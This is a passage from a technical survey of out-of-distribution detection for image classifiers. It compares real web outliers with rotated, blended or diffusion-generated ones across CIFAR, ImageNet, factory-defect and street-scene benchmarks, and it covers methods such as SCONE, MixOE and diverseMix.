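This could be because ImageNet overlaps with CIFAR-10. The Tiny Images set is a 300,000-image subset of 80 Million Tiny Images, from which its creators removed the classes in CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and two scene datasets. ImageNet contains dogs, cats and other CIFAR-10 classes, so training pushes the student towards a uniform output on some images that show known classes. Rafiee and colleagues rotated the ImageNet photographs because this reduces the overlap. Two of the test sets consist of ImageNet classes, which should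 have favoured ImageNet as a source of outliers.

The STL10 results suggest another problem with real outliers. ImageNet photographs raised AUROC on STL10 from 66.50 to 77.65, while rotated CIFAR-10 images raised it to 69.11. Since most STL10 pictures show known classes, much of the gain from ImageNet may come from detecting that the pictures belong to a different dataset. *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) states that when auxiliary outliers come from another dataset, the detector tends to overfit the covariate shift between the two. Rafiee and colleagues removed one difference between the datasets by shrinking the auxiliary images to CIFAR-10's size, but others could remain.

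Using the original ImageNet photographs as outliers improved detection by about 2 points. Shuffling their patches or pixels removed this benefit, and all three kinds of shuffled photograph gave an average score close to or below the score without outliers. Rafiee and colleagues argue that good outliers keep the low-level features of the ID images, such as edges and textures, but change what the image shows. Shuffling disturbs those low-level features.

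Shuffled training images might still improve detection, because Rafiee and colleagues shuffled only ImageNet photographs. Shuffled CIFAR-10 images improved detection in CSI, but CSI uses a different loss.

Small differences in the table may be due to chance. When the possible rotations included 0°, the average score was 90.09, lower than for either unrotated or fully rotated ImageNet photographs. One might expect a score between the two, since about a quarter of the photographs stay upright. The results for Tiny Images with and without rotation are identical to two decimal places on two of the eight test sets, which may be a copying error.

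The usefulness of rotated training images also depended on the ID data. On CIFAR-100, Rafiee and colleagues tested them only together with rotated ImageNet photographs. Adding the rotated training images to these photographs lowered the average AUROC over the eight test sets from about 82.4 to 77.0. They conclude that rotations produce worse outliers for CIFAR-100 than for CIFAR-10.

### Rotations against photographs with one normal class

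Experiments with a single normal class appear to favour real outliers more strongly. Liznerski and colleagues compared their own detectors with published results, including those of CSI, which trains a network to tell images from rotated copies of themselves:

| Method | Real outliers? | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, 30 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting transformations | No | 90.1 | 84.8 |
| CSI | No | 94.3 | 91.6 |
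| Predicting transformations | Yes | 95.6 | 85.7 |
| Plain binary classifier | Yes | 96.1 | 97.7 |

The plain classifier beat CSI by 1.8 points on CIFAR-10 and by 6.1 on ImageNet. However, the two methods also use different losses and scores, and Liznerski and colleagues took the CSI figures from earlier publications instead of running CSI themselves. Their results show that a simple method with real outliers can beat a complicated one without them, but not how much of the difference comes from the outliers.

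The method that predicts transformations gives a cleaner test of adding real outliers, because it was evaluated both with and without them. It applies transformations to each normal image and learns to identify which ones it used. For outliers, it learns to assign every possible answer the same probability. Real outliers improved its AUROC by 5.5 points on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet they improved it by only 0.9 points, less than the gain from switching to CSI, which used no real outliers.

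Two implementations of the same type of classifier can produce very different results. An earlier group trained a binary classifier using real outliers and the focal loss, which gives more weight to examples that are hard to classify. Its average AUROC on the ImageNet classes was only 56.1, while Liznerski and colleagues' own version scored 97.5. They could not explain the difference because the earlier group's experimental code was not public. This 41-point gap is several times the gap between CSI and the plain classifier.

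All of these detectors learned from scratch. Liznerski and colleagues also tested CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and text. To decide whether a picture shows a dog, CLIP compares how well the picture matches "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of something". Without further training, it averaged 98.5 on CIFAR-10 and 99.88 on the ImageNet classes, higher than every method in the table.

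Fine-tuning CLIP with normal images and real outliers raised these scores to 99.6 and 99.90, which are too high for these two benchmarks to show much difference between sources of outliers. On handwritten digits, fine-tuning raised the average from 59.0 to 96.0, so training outliers can still help a large pretrained model when the images are unlike ordinary photographs. CLIP's training images may have included some of the classes that serve as anomalies here, though its developers found that removing overlapping images made little difference on average.

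### Factory defects

Liznerski and colleagues' plain classifier scored only about 66 at detecting factory defects in the MVTec-AD dataset when its outliers were web photographs. Their distance-based model did slightly better, at about 70. They contrast these scores with about 99 for a leading method by Roth and colleagues, which uses features from a pretrained network and no web photographs as outliers.

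That contrast shows that web photographs are a bad choice for this task. It does not show that augmentation works well, because the leading method relies on features learned from other images, so we cannot attribute its score to artificial defects.

Better evidence comes from the detector of Mirzaei and colleagues, which was trained on artificial defects. It scored 95.0 on industrial images when its outliers were made by copying a patch of an image to another place. That is more than 20 points above the scores with web photographs, but the two groups used different detectors, so the outliers may not account for the whole difference.

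The type of augmentation mattered just as much. The same detector scored only 64.3 with rotated images as outliers, no better than Liznerski and colleagues' detectors did with web photographs.

Real industrial images might make better outliers than web photographs, but Liznerski and colleagues note that industrial images are less widely available. A developer who has a few photographs of real defects could also train on those.

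### Generated objects in street scenes

A 2026 study tested artificial outliers on a more complicated task, object detection for self-driving cars. The detector must locate unfamiliar obstacles in a street scene, not just flag the whole image as unusual. Standard detectors learn to treat anything outside their known classes as background, so they may not report a sheep in the road.

Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure*, added unusual objects to real street photographs:

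1. They asked ChatGPT for objects that would be unusual in a street and obtained 90 types, including animals and household items.
2. A diffusion model painted these objects into the photographs, either replacing a known object or filling an empty part of the road.
3. A second model checked whether the intended object had appeared and drew a tighter box around it.
4. They fine-tuned a detector on the edited photographs, with one extra class for all the unusual objects.

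The main training set had 10,702 photographs containing 15,604 artificial outliers. The researchers tested the detectors on real unfamiliar objects and scored them by average precision (AP). AP is higher when a detector finds more of the objects, draws more accurate boxes around them and raises fewer false alarms, up to 100% for a perfect detector.

| Test set | Best earlier result | Best result with artificial outliers |
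|---|---|---|
| RoadObstacle | 48.5% | 57.6% |
| RoadAnomaly | 22.7% | 29.4% |
| Fishyscapes | 22.7% | 39.2% |

The earlier results come from a detector that finds objects from text descriptions, without training on outliers. The new results come from three fine-tuned detectors, and the best one differs between test sets. The difference in results therefore reflects the detectors and their training as well as the outliers.

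Ilyas and colleagues better isolated the effect of the outliers by varying the number of edited photographs while keeping the detector and the total number of photographs the same. With no artificial outliers, AP on RoadObstacle was 12.0%. It rose to 46.4% with a quarter of the edited photographs and to 48.7% with all of them. On RoadAnomaly, it rose from 2.4% to 26.1% and then stayed about the same.

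The detectors did not depend heavily on seeing the same object types in training and testing. Twenty of the 90 object types used in training also appeared in the test sets. For one detector, removing these 20 from training lowered AP by at most 1.5 percentage points, while removing 20 types absent from the test sets lowered it by less than 1 point. For another detector, either change lowered AP on a fourth test set by about 4 points. Ilyas and colleagues attribute these losses mainly to the reduced variety of training objects.

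Label quality mattered more than the number of outliers or the types of object. Ilyas and colleagues found 1,307 cases in which the diffusion model had replaced a car with another car instead of an unusual object. Restoring the original images and labels raised AP for cars from 51.0% to 54.7%.

The results show that artificial outliers can prepare a detector for real ones, but not that they are better than collected outliers. The study did not include a version with real outliers or with simple random augmentation. The closest alternative was an earlier method that creates outliers in the network's internal features rather than as images. It scored 1.4% on RoadObstacle, against 47.6% for the new method in the same comparison. However, the earlier method judges only objects that the detector has already located, so it could not learn to find those the detector missed.

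The following table brings together the main comparisons. Scores are AUROC except for street scenes, which use AP:

| Task | Source of scores | Transformed or generated outliers | Real outliers | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-tailed CIFAR-10 | Shin and Chung | Random crops: 83.6 | Web photographs: 92.9 | Outliers affect only normalisation statistics |
| CIFAR-10 classifier | Hendrycks and colleagues | GAN images: 89.6 | Web photographs: 97.2 | Real images added to a GAN-trained classifier |
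| CIFAR-100 classifier | *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* | Diffusion images: 90.2 | Web photographs: 91.3 | Different numbers of outliers; FPR95 favours the generated images |
| CIFAR-10 without labels | Rafiee and colleagues | Rotated training images: 92.0 | ImageNet: 91.7; Tiny Images: 93.3 | Some test sets share classes with the training data |
| One normal CIFAR-10 class | Liznerski and colleagues | CSI with rotations: 94.3 | Plain classifier: 96.1 | Different losses and scores |
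| One normal ImageNet class | Liznerski and colleagues | CSI with rotations: 91.6 | Plain classifier: 97.7 | Different losses and scores |
| Factory defects | Mirzaei and colleagues; Liznerski and colleagues | Moved patches: 95.0 | Web photographs: about 66 to 70 | Different detectors |
| Street scenes | Ilyas and colleagues | Painted-in objects: 57.6%, 29.4% and 39.2% | Not tested | No version with real outliers or random augmentation |

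## Results by kind of shift: new classes, distant inputs and familiar classes in new conditions

Most of the scores in the previous section are averages over several test sets, and an average can hide opposite effects. A set of training outliers may help a detector reject new kinds of object but not textures or digits, and it may also make the detector reject blurred photographs of classes it knows.

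### Near and far outliers

In their OpenOOD v1.5 benchmark, Zhang and colleagues report results for near-OOD and far-OOD images separately. The training, validation and test outliers in v1.5 have no classes in common, whereas in the first version some classes appeared among both the training and the test outliers.

For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, one of the near-OOD test sets is Tiny ImageNet, whose 200 classes also belong to the 1,000-class version of ImageNet. The researchers took the other 800 classes, removed 203 that were relevant to CIFAR, and used the remaining 597 as training outliers. For a larger task, ImageNet-200, they used 200 ImageNet classes as ID data and the other 800 as training outliers. They trained each network three times and averaged the AUROCs:

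| ID data | Near-OOD, MSP without outliers | Near-OOD, OE | Far-OOD, MSP without outliers | Far-OOD, OE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.03 | 94.82 | 90.73 | 96.00 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.27 | 88.30 | 77.76 | 81.41 |
| ImageNet-200 | 83.34 | 84.84 | 90.13 | 89.02 |

OE improved near-OOD detection on all three tasks, but only slightly on ImageNet-200. It also made far-OOD detection on ImageNet-200 worse by 1.1 points, which is several times the variation between training runs.

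The CIFAR-100 results are unusual because, after OE, the near outliers were easier to detect than the far ones. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the resemblance between the training outliers and the Tiny ImageNet photographs in the near-OOD test. Both come from ImageNet, although their classes don't overlap. The other near-OOD test set is CIFAR-10, which OE barely helped a CIFAR-100 classifier detect in the 2018 experiments. If OE barely helped on CIFAR-10 here too, AUROC on Tiny ImageNet must have risen by about 16 points to produce the average gain of 8.

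They conclude that training outliers help mainly when the test outliers are similar, and that OE does not seem to help with far outliers. Their figures only partly support the second claim. On CIFAR-10, OE raised far-OOD AUROC by more than 5 points, although the training outliers were photographs of objects and the far test sets contained digits, textures and scenes. But detectors that use no outliers could do better. On CIFAR-100, a score based on the distance to the nearest training images reached a far-OOD AUROC of 82.40 with an ordinarily trained network, a point above OE.

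The same benchmark includes several methods that randomly transform the training images. These are the results on ImageNet-200:

| Training method | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 83.34 | 90.13 |
| OE | 84.84 | 89.02 |
| RotPred | 81.59 | 92.56 |
| AugMix | 83.49 | 90.68 |
| RegMixup | 84.13 | 90.81 |
| StyleAugment | 80.99 | 88.44 |

RotPred also teaches the classifier to predict how far an image has been rotated. The last three methods add altered images to ordinary training. AugMix blends several randomly altered copies of a photograph and keeps its label, RegMixup blends two photographs and their labels, and StyleAugment changes the artistic style of photographs.

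RotPred had the opposite effect to OE, improving far-OOD detection and harming near-OOD detection. A network can often predict the orientation of an unfamiliar animal correctly, so rotation prediction may do little to detect a new class that resembles the known ones. RotPred did better on CIFAR-10, where its near-OOD AUROC was 92.68, compared with 94.82 for OE and 88.03 for the baseline. RegMixup gave about half of OE's near-OOD gain without OE's loss in far-OOD detection.

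CSI, which treats rotated copies of an image as different images, performed worse in this benchmark than in its original experiments. On CIFAR-10 it scored 89.51 on near-OOD images and 92.00 on far-OOD images, both only slightly better than ordinary training. On CIFAR-100 its far-OOD score was 66.31, over 11 points below ordinary training.

### How much the training outliers must resemble the test outliers

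Wang and colleagues tested OE on small and large tasks. On CIFAR-10, OE with 300,000 web photographs as outliers raised the average AUROC over six test sets from 94.38 to 98.58, with the highest logit as the score in both cases.

They then used full-size photographs and new classes chosen to be either easy or hard to distinguish from the known ones. They tried two sources of training outliers: Places, a collection of scenes, and YFCC15M, a collection of 15 million photographs from Flickr. These are some of the AUROCs:

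| New classes to detect | No outliers | OE with Places | OE with YFCC15M |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, easy | 80.28 | 82.42 | 79.37 |
| ImageNet, hard | 75.05 | 75.58 | 72.55 |
| Birds, hard | 79.33 | 73.83 | 70.28 |
| Cars, hard | 82.24 | 78.69 | 71.34 |
| Aircraft, hard | 82.55 | 79.19 | 66.63 |

Scenes helped a little when the known classes came from ImageNet. Both collections made it harder to detect unfamiliar bird species and aircraft models, and the Flickr photographs lowered AUROC for aircraft by almost 16 points. As with factory defects, training on unrelated photographs does little to teach the network fine distinctions, and it may even erase some the network had already learned.

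Wang and colleagues tested whether resemblance between test and training outliers explained the difference between small and large tasks. They passed both kinds of outliers through a network, scaled each feature vector to the same length, and, for each test set, averaged the distances from its outliers to their nearest training outliers. OE did worse as this average distance grew, on both small and large tasks, and a second measure of distance gave the same pattern.

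This is a correlation across a modest number of datasets, and the more distant test sets may have been harder for other reasons. A further experiment kept the task small, with CIFAR-10 as the ID data, and replaced the original 300,000 web photographs used as training outliers with the Flickr collection, which is 50 times larger. Detection did not improve, which supports the view that the choice of images matters more than their number.

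Li and colleagues found a related problem in classifiers trained without outliers. Using a network trained on ImageNet, they scored images by the distance between their features and those of the training data. Most features only added noise to this distance, so they kept the few directions that best distinguished one set of new classes. Detection of those classes improved, but detection of textures and of photographs of plants and animals became significantly worse. If different outliers stand out in different features, training that emphasises the features useful for detecting one kind can weaken detection of another. This may explain the far-OOD score on ImageNet-200.

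Developers who want to detect near-OOD images could therefore make training outliers that resemble the known data in everything except the object. Yoon, Yoon and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-based Semantic Outlier Generation via Nuisance Awareness for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, did this with a diffusion model. They partly covered each training photograph with noise and let the model restore it while steering it in three ways:

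1. In the regions most closely tied to the original class, the model moves away from that class.
2. In the regions least tied to it, such as the background, the model keeps the original content.
3. It adds a new class outside the background regions, for example turning a barn into an airliner.

The classifier then trains on these images with the OE loss and an extra term that reduces what each outlier's features share with those of its source photograph. With ImageNet-200 as the ID data, near-OOD AUROC reached about 88, roughly 6 points above the comparison methods. The extra loss term may account for part of that gain.

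### Accepting familiar classes in new conditions

None of the tests above measures familiar-class coverage. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) shows that detectors can be sensitive to harmless changes. In one example, zooming in slightly on a photograph of an ostrich, a class the network knew, left the predicted class unchanged but lowered the photograph's rank among the test images by 38% under one detection score and 40% under another. The paper also compared artistic pictures of known classes with ordinary photographs of new classes. When the two were at similar distances from the training data, detectors responded more strongly to the change of style than to the change of class.

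Full-spectrum testing counts these responses as mistakes because it adds altered images of known classes to the ID side. Suppose a detector gives every sharp photograph of a dog an MSP of 0.9, every photograph of a fox 0.6 and every blurred photograph of a dog 0.5. Its AUROC is 100% on an ordinary test, where all the dog photographs are sharp. If half of them are blurred, the detector ranks the fox as more unusual in only half of the dog-fox pairs, and its AUROC falls to 50%.

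Zhang and colleagues used three kinds of shifted image: photographs with corruptions such as noise and blur, artistic renditions, and newly collected photographs of the same classes. With all 1,000 ImageNet classes as ID data, these images lowered the near-OOD AUROC of most detectors by more than 10 points, and that of MSP from 76.02 to 60.79.

Label-preserving augmentation recovered part of this loss. The table gives full-spectrum AUROCs with and without AugMix for three detection scores:

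| Score | Near-OOD, ordinary training | Near-OOD, AugMix | Far-OOD, ordinary training | Far-OOD, AugMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 60.79 | 63.14 | 72.32 | 74.62 |
| GradNorm | 62.70 | 67.10 | 83.49 | 81.29 |
| SHE | 61.21 | 69.66 | 83.04 | 83.06 |

SHE compares an image's features just before the final layer with those of the training images in each class. GradNorm uses the size of the gradient produced by comparing the network's output with uniform probabilities. AugMix with SHE gave the best near-OOD result in the full-spectrum test, 8.45 points above SHE with ordinary training, but did not change far-OOD detection.

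Zhang and colleagues suggest that training on more varied images leads the network to rely on what defines a class instead of on incidental patterns, such as fine texture, that outliers may share. AugMix also made the network slightly more accurate on the ID images, including altered ones. Because AugMix produces no outliers, these gains come from better coverage of the known classes.

The benefit depended on the augmentation and the detection score. RandAugment, which applies a few randomly chosen operations to each image, raised SHE's near-OOD result to 64.41 but lowered its far-OOD result from 83.04 to 76.68. Mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels, could reduce performance more. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, Wang and colleagues found that it lowered the energy score's average AUROC from 94.53 to 83.48. They think that dividing a label between two classes reduces the largest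 logits, which the energy score depends on.

An augmentation can improve classification in new conditions while ruining detection of new classes. In *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (Bai, Canal and colleagues, 2023), Mixup raised a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy on noisy photographs from 75% to 79%, but AUROC for detecting house numbers, again with the energy score, fell from 90.96 to 18.78. The detector now ranked most house numbers as more familiar than the CIFAR-10 photographs.

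Zhang and colleagues did not train OE on the 1,000-class task because it is hard to find outliers that do not overlap with the test sets. Their results on that task therefore show how much label-preserving augmentation can help, but not whether it beats OE.

Wang and colleagues did train OE with ImageNet as the ID data, and their results offer some indirect evidence. They treated corrupted photographs as images to detect, whereas a full-spectrum test counts them as ID. AUROC for detecting them fell from 67.92 with ordinary training to 61.77 with Places as the outliers and 64.12 with the Flickr photographs. They count this as a failure, but in a full-spectrum test it would mean fewer false alarms on corrupted images.

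They also proposed a measure that takes the classifier's answer into account. Accepting an image counts as correct if the classifier names its class correctly, and flagging an altered image counts as correct if the classifier would have got it wrong. For example, a slightly blurred photo of a dog should be accepted if the network still recognises the dog, but flagged if it mistakes the dog for a cat. Averaged over many thresholds, the share of correct decisions with the MSP was 66.1% for ordinary training and 62.3% for OE with the Flickr photographs. OE therefore seems to have made the whole system slightly less useful under these conditions, although a less accurate classifier could lower this measure even if the detector were no worse.

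Large pretrained networks may reduce the need for both auxiliary outlier data and random augmentation. Zhang and colleagues also tested DINOv2, a 2023 network that learned from a large image collection without labels and had no special training for detection. A simple classifier trained on its features did better than a network trained only on ImageNet, for both near and far outliers, in the ordinary and full-spectrum tests.

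### Learning from a pool that contains everything

So far the unlabelled images have stood only for outliers. A deployed classifier receives a mixture of familiar images, familiar classes in new conditions, and new classes, all without labels. Bai and colleagues describe this pool as

pool = (1 − a − b) × familiar images + a × altered images of known classes + b × images of new classes

where a and b are the shares of altered images and new classes. In their main experiments, a was 50% and b was 10%. The familiar images came from CIFAR-10, the altered ones were CIFAR-10 photographs with added noise, and the new classes came from a separate dataset, such as house numbers.

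Standard OE treats the whole pool as outliers, although 90% of the pool images here show known classes. An earlier method, WOODS, allows for some familiar images in the pool. It gives as many pool images as possible a positive energy, which marks them as outliers, while limiting how often it flags labelled images and how much its classification loss can rise. WOODS largely avoids flagging clean CIFAR-10 photographs in the pool, because the network cannot flag them without also flagging the labelled ones. But the boundary tends to settle just outside the labelled images, so the noisy photographs are flagged as outliers.

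Bai and colleagues' method, SCONE, changes one of these limits. It requires labelled images to have energies below a negative number η, not merely below zero. The full procedure minimises the number of pool images with energy at or below zero, under two constraints:

- At most 5% of labelled images may have an energy of η or more.
- The classification loss on labelled images may be at most twice that of the network before this training.

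The method replaces the counts with smooth approximations to make training possible. Pushing the energy of the labelled images well below zero also lowers the energy of images with similar features. Noisy images of dogs usually have features close to those of clean ones, so their energy falls too. Images of house numbers have less similar features, so their energy can stay above zero.

Bai and colleagues proved a simple version of this for two classes. Suppose that moving an image's features by one unit changes the gap between the two logits by at most L, and that every altered image lies within δ units of a labelled image of the same class. If the network classifies all the labelled images correctly and gives them energies below η, it also classifies every altered image correctly as long as

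η < −ln 2 − Lδ/2

For example, if L = 2 and δ = 1.5, an alteration can change the gap by at most 3. The condition then requires η to be below about −2.19. This guarantees a gap of more than 3 for every labelled image, so the alteration cannot reverse the prediction.

The proof sets the two logits to half the gap and minus half the gap, which keeps the energy at or below −ln 2 for every input. A detector that flags positive energies would then accept everything. The result therefore helps explain why altered images are easier to classify, but not how the detector rejects new classes.

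In the experiments, the detector had to do both. These are the results with house numbers as the new class:

| Training method | Accuracy on noisy CIFAR-10 photographs | House numbers missed when accepting 95% of ID images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, energy score | 75.05% | 35.59% |
| OE on the whole pool | 37.61% | 0.84% |
| WOODS | 52.76% | 2.11% |
| SCONE | 84.69% | 10.86% |

OE detected nearly all the house numbers but halved the classifier's accuracy on noisy photographs. Accuracy on clean photographs stayed near 95% for all four methods, so an ordinary test, without noisy photographs, would have made OE look like a clear success.

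The noisy photographs in the pool caused the damage. When Bai and colleagues left them out, WOODS classified 76.44% of noisy test photographs correctly, about as many as ordinary training. SCONE's accuracy on noisy test photographs, by contrast, rose from 76.52% with no noisy photographs in the pool to 86.18% when they made up 90% of the pool.

SCONE's better classification came with more missed outliers. With η at −2, it classified 58% of noisy photographs correctly and missed 3% of house numbers. With η at −10, it classified 85% correctly and missed 11%. Lowering η to −20 did not improve accuracy further but raised the share of missed house numbers to 19%. With 100 ImageNet classes, SCONE also classified more noisy photographs correctly than WOODS (65% against 44%) but missed more outliers (27% against 10.5%).

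These tests are easier than OpenOOD's in one respect, because the house numbers in the pool and in the test come from the same dataset, and so does the noise. This setup suits a system that learns from the inputs it already receives, but it shows little about how SCONE would handle an outlier or a type of damage that was not in the pool.

*Bridging OOD Detection and Generalization* (Wang and Li, 2024) used random augmentation to find structure in the same kind of pool, which supplied the real outliers. The method links images that augmentation could produce from the same original, as well as labelled images of the same class, then trains a network to give linked images similar features and unlinked images different ones. If crops, blurring and colour changes make a painted tiger resemble a sketched one, their features end up close together, while a panda's stay apart. Compared with SCONE,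 the method lowered the share of missed outliers by an average of 8.34% across five datasets.

### When a pool teaches the style of a dataset

Even without deliberate noise, a pool collected from the web will usually contain some of the known classes. Suppose the cat-and-dog classifier trains on its own photographs and treats a whole web collection, including some pictures of dogs, as outliers. Training then pushes the network towards high confidence on its own dog photographs and low confidence on those from the web. Any consistent difference between the collections, such as resolution, compression or framing, can help separate the two groups, but the features of dogs cannot.

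A network that learns these differences will do well in a test where all the outliers come from other datasets. But in use it may accept a fox photographed with the original camera and reject a dog photographed with a new one. *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) proposes avoiding this by sorting the pool automatically, because removing the known classes by hand is expensive.

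The method first trains the classifier on labelled images for 30 passes. It then calculates the negative energy of every labelled image, which is high when the network finds an image familiar, and uses these scores to set two thresholds. For CIFAR-10, the upper threshold is the value that 90% of labelled images fall below, and the lower one is the value that 30% fall below. On every later pass, each pool image goes into one of three groups:

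- Above the upper threshold, it joins the labelled data under the class the network predicts.
- Below the lower threshold, it serves as an outlier in the OE loss.
- Between the two, it takes no part in that pass.

Suppose the thresholds are 12 and 7. A web photograph of a dog with a score of 13 becomes another training example for "dog", a bicycle with a score of 4 becomes an outlier, and a half-hidden cat with a score of 9 is left out for now. If the cat's score rises enough during training, the method can use the picture later. Another loss term gives images of the same class similar features and treats all the chosen outliers as one extra group. The method then retrains the network on the final selection.

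The tests judge each image by its class and not by the dataset it came from, so a dog from Tiny ImageNet counts as ID for a CIFAR-10 classifier. This penalises a detector that has only learned to recognise CIFAR-10's style. With Tiny ImageNet as the unlabelled pool, the averages over six test sets were:

| ID data | Method | AUROC | Outliers missed when accepting 95% of ID images |
|---|---|---|---|
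| CIFAR-10 | OE on the whole pool | 88.93 | 50.53% |
| CIFAR-10 | Sorted pool | 97.52 | 13.06% |
| CIFAR-100 | OE on the whole pool | 78.46 | 80.06% |
| CIFAR-100 | Sorted pool | 84.53 | 60.37% |

An ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, trained without an outlier pool, had an AUROC of 92.89 and missed 46.03% of outliers. OE on the whole pool therefore did worse than this classifier, although the two results may come from different implementations.

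The method also adds a loss term and a second round of training, so sorting was not the only cause of the improvement. Without the group of undecided images, the method missed 20.49% of outliers on CIFAR-10 instead of 13.06%. Leaving the OE loss out of the second round had a larger effect, raising the share missed to 29.01%. Real outliers were therefore still very useful once the network was no longer trained to treat familiar classes as outliers.

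The thresholds also mattered. With the upper threshold at the 60th percentile for labelled images and the lower one at the 10th, the detector missed 85.33% of outliers. Raising only the upper threshold, to the 90th percentile, reduced this to 13.69%. At the 60th percentile, the network probably mistook many new objects for members of known classes and then trained on those mistakes. The results also favour the method somewhat, because Tiny ImageNet was both the pool and one of the six test sets.

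Outliers made from the training images avoid differences between datasets. But if all the normal images share a style, the detector may still use that style to decide what is normal, as Mirzaei, Nafez and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Contrastive Teacher-Student Framework for Novelty Detection Under Style Shifts*. For instance, a detector trained on photographs of German streets may reject ordinary streets elsewhere because the light is different.

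Their method uses random augmentation for both kinds of coverage. A pretrained network estimates which parts of a photograph matter most to its prediction, in the original and in a lightly altered copy. The method selects the parts that matter in both, then creates an outlier by applying two strong transformations to a region chosen from those parts. The region covers 20% to 50% of the image, and the background is left unchanged.

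Both normal images and outliers then receive mild changes, such as shifts in colour, that do not alter which group an image belongs to. Since the same styles appear in both groups, style no longer helps to separate them, and the detector has to use the distorted object. Transforming the whole image, as many earlier methods did, does not necessarily stop the detector from relying on style.

Mirzaei and colleagues' method improved AUROC over other methods by up to 12.7 points when the test images had a new style and by up to 6.7 points when they did not. They expect it to work best when real outliers are small alterations of normal images. A photo of an otherwise normal street with an unfamiliar obstacle fits that description much better than an image of a page of text.

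## Methods that combine or extend the two sources

Outlier Exposure depends on what its auxiliary set contains. If the set is small or has little in common with the known classes, a developer can widen it with augmentation, for example by blending outliers with training images or with one another, or by altering them until they are harder for the classifier to reject. Other methods use no auxiliary set and place artificial outliers at chosen positions rather than the random ones that random augmentation produces.

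### MixOE: blending known images with outliers

Zhang, Inkawhich and colleagues (2021), in *Mixture Outlier Exposure*, studied classifiers whose classes closely resemble one another, such as bird species or aircraft models. They used four datasets, one each of aircraft, cars, butterflies and birds. In each, they left some classes out of training to serve as near outliers, and used images from the other three datasets as far outliers. The auxiliary set was about 1.9 million web photographs, from which they had removed everything related to the four subjects.

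Plain OE helped only with the far outliers. In one test with aircraft, it raised the share of far outliers caught from 75.0% to 99.3%, at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images. The share of unfamiliar aircraft caught fell from 29.9% to 27.8%. To find out why, the researchers plotted the network's features. The web photographs surrounded the far outliers but did not cover the much wider area where the near outliers lay, often close to the known classes or among them.

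MixOE fills the gap with blends of ID images and outliers:

mixed image = λ × ID image + (1 − λ) × outlier

target = λ × label of the ID image + (1 − λ) × uniform distribution

Here λ is the ID image's share of the blend, not the weight on the outlier loss. With K classes, the target probability for the ID image's class is λ + (1 − λ)/K, which falls linearly from 1 for a pure ID image to 1/K for a pure outlier.

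Suppose a classifier is trained to recognize dogs, cats and rabbits, and the program blends 70% of a dog photograph with 30% of a bicycle photograph. A pixel with a value of 0.60 in the dog photograph and 0.20 in the bicycle photograph becomes 0.7 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.48. The bicycle's 30% is split equally among the three classes, so the target is 0.7 + 0.3/3 = 0.80 for "dog" and 0.10 each for "cat" and "rabbit". Training moves the model's dog probability for this blend toward 0.80, lowering it if it is 0.95 and raising it if it is 0.60.

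MixOE draws a new λ at random for each blend. A second version pastes a rectangle from one image into the other, and λ is the ID image's share of the area. If λ were always zero, MixOE would be the same as OE.

This table gives the change in the percentage of outliers caught, compared with MSP after ordinary training and averaged over three choices of left-out classes:

| ID data | Far, OE | Far, MixOE (pasting) | Near, OE | Near, MixOE (pasting) |
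|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | +27.6 | +28.0 | −1.3 | +8.0 |
| Cars | +12.5 | +12.5 | −3.6 | +12.8 |
| Butterflies | +4.9 | +5.4 | −1.8 | +7.4 |
| Birds | +29.3 | +23.2 | −1.0 | +4.3 |

MixOE improved near-outlier detection on all four datasets, but its pasting version still detected only 25% to 28% of unfamiliar birds.

Part of the improvement came from blending alone. When Zhang and colleagues blended ID images with one another, using no auxiliary data, detection of near outliers improved, though by less than with MixOE, and detection of far outliers rarely improved.

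Simply adding OE to that kind of blending reduced accuracy by up to 10% and could make detection worse than with ordinary training. The researchers attribute this to a conflict between the two losses. A half-cat, half-dog image and an outlier can have similar features, but one loss trains the model to split probability between "cat" and "dog", while the other trains it to give all classes equal probability.

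MixOE also made the classifiers about 1 point more accurate on average, while OE made them 0.3 points less accurate. These datasets often have only tens of images per class, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that blends that are mostly an ID image act as extra training examples. If so, blending provides some coverage of the familiar classes as well as of outliers.

### Where MixOE fell below OE

The advantage did not carry over to more general classifiers. *Diversified Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Informative Extrapolation* (Zhu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) compared the two methods at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, MixOE missed 35.26% of outliers and OE missed 27.67%. With ImageNet, the figures were 70.12% and 61.94%. With CIFAR-10, there was almost no difference.

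The CIFAR-100 average obscures the fact that MixOE did better than OE on some outliers and worse on others. In one collection of scenes that was difficult for both methods, MixOE missed 73% of outliers, compared with 77% for OE. But in a set of cropped scenes that was easy for OE, MixOE missed 33.6%, compared with 4.6% for OE. This is probably because MixOE blends every outlier it uses, so the network gets little training on unblended ones.

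Yao and colleagues also found MixOE weaker than OE on both CIFAR datasets. On ImageNet-200, MixOE's near-OOD AUROC was 83.42, against 86.86 for OE. This is surprising because MixOE was designed to detect near outliers. However, the known classes and the near outliers in that test were both varied, so the result may be weak evidence of how well MixOE can tell one species of bird from another.

### diverseMix: blending outliers with one another

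A blend of two outliers contains nothing from the known classes, so it can keep the ordinary outlier target. Yao and colleagues use such blends in diverseMix to add new kinds of outlier, which their diversity bound favours. For each training batch, the method works as follows:

1. Score every outlier with the current model. A high score means that the model finds the outlier familiar.
2. Pair the outliers at random.
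3. Divide the two scores in each pair by a temperature, T, and apply the softmax to get two weights that add up to one.
4. Draw the proportions of the blend at random, with these weights as their averages.
5. Blend the two images and train on the result as an outlier.

Suppose a bicycle scores 12 and a lamp post scores 2. With T = 10, the weights are 0.73 and 0.27, so the average blend is 73% bicycle. The model has more to learn from the bicycle because it currently rates the bicycle as more like a known class.

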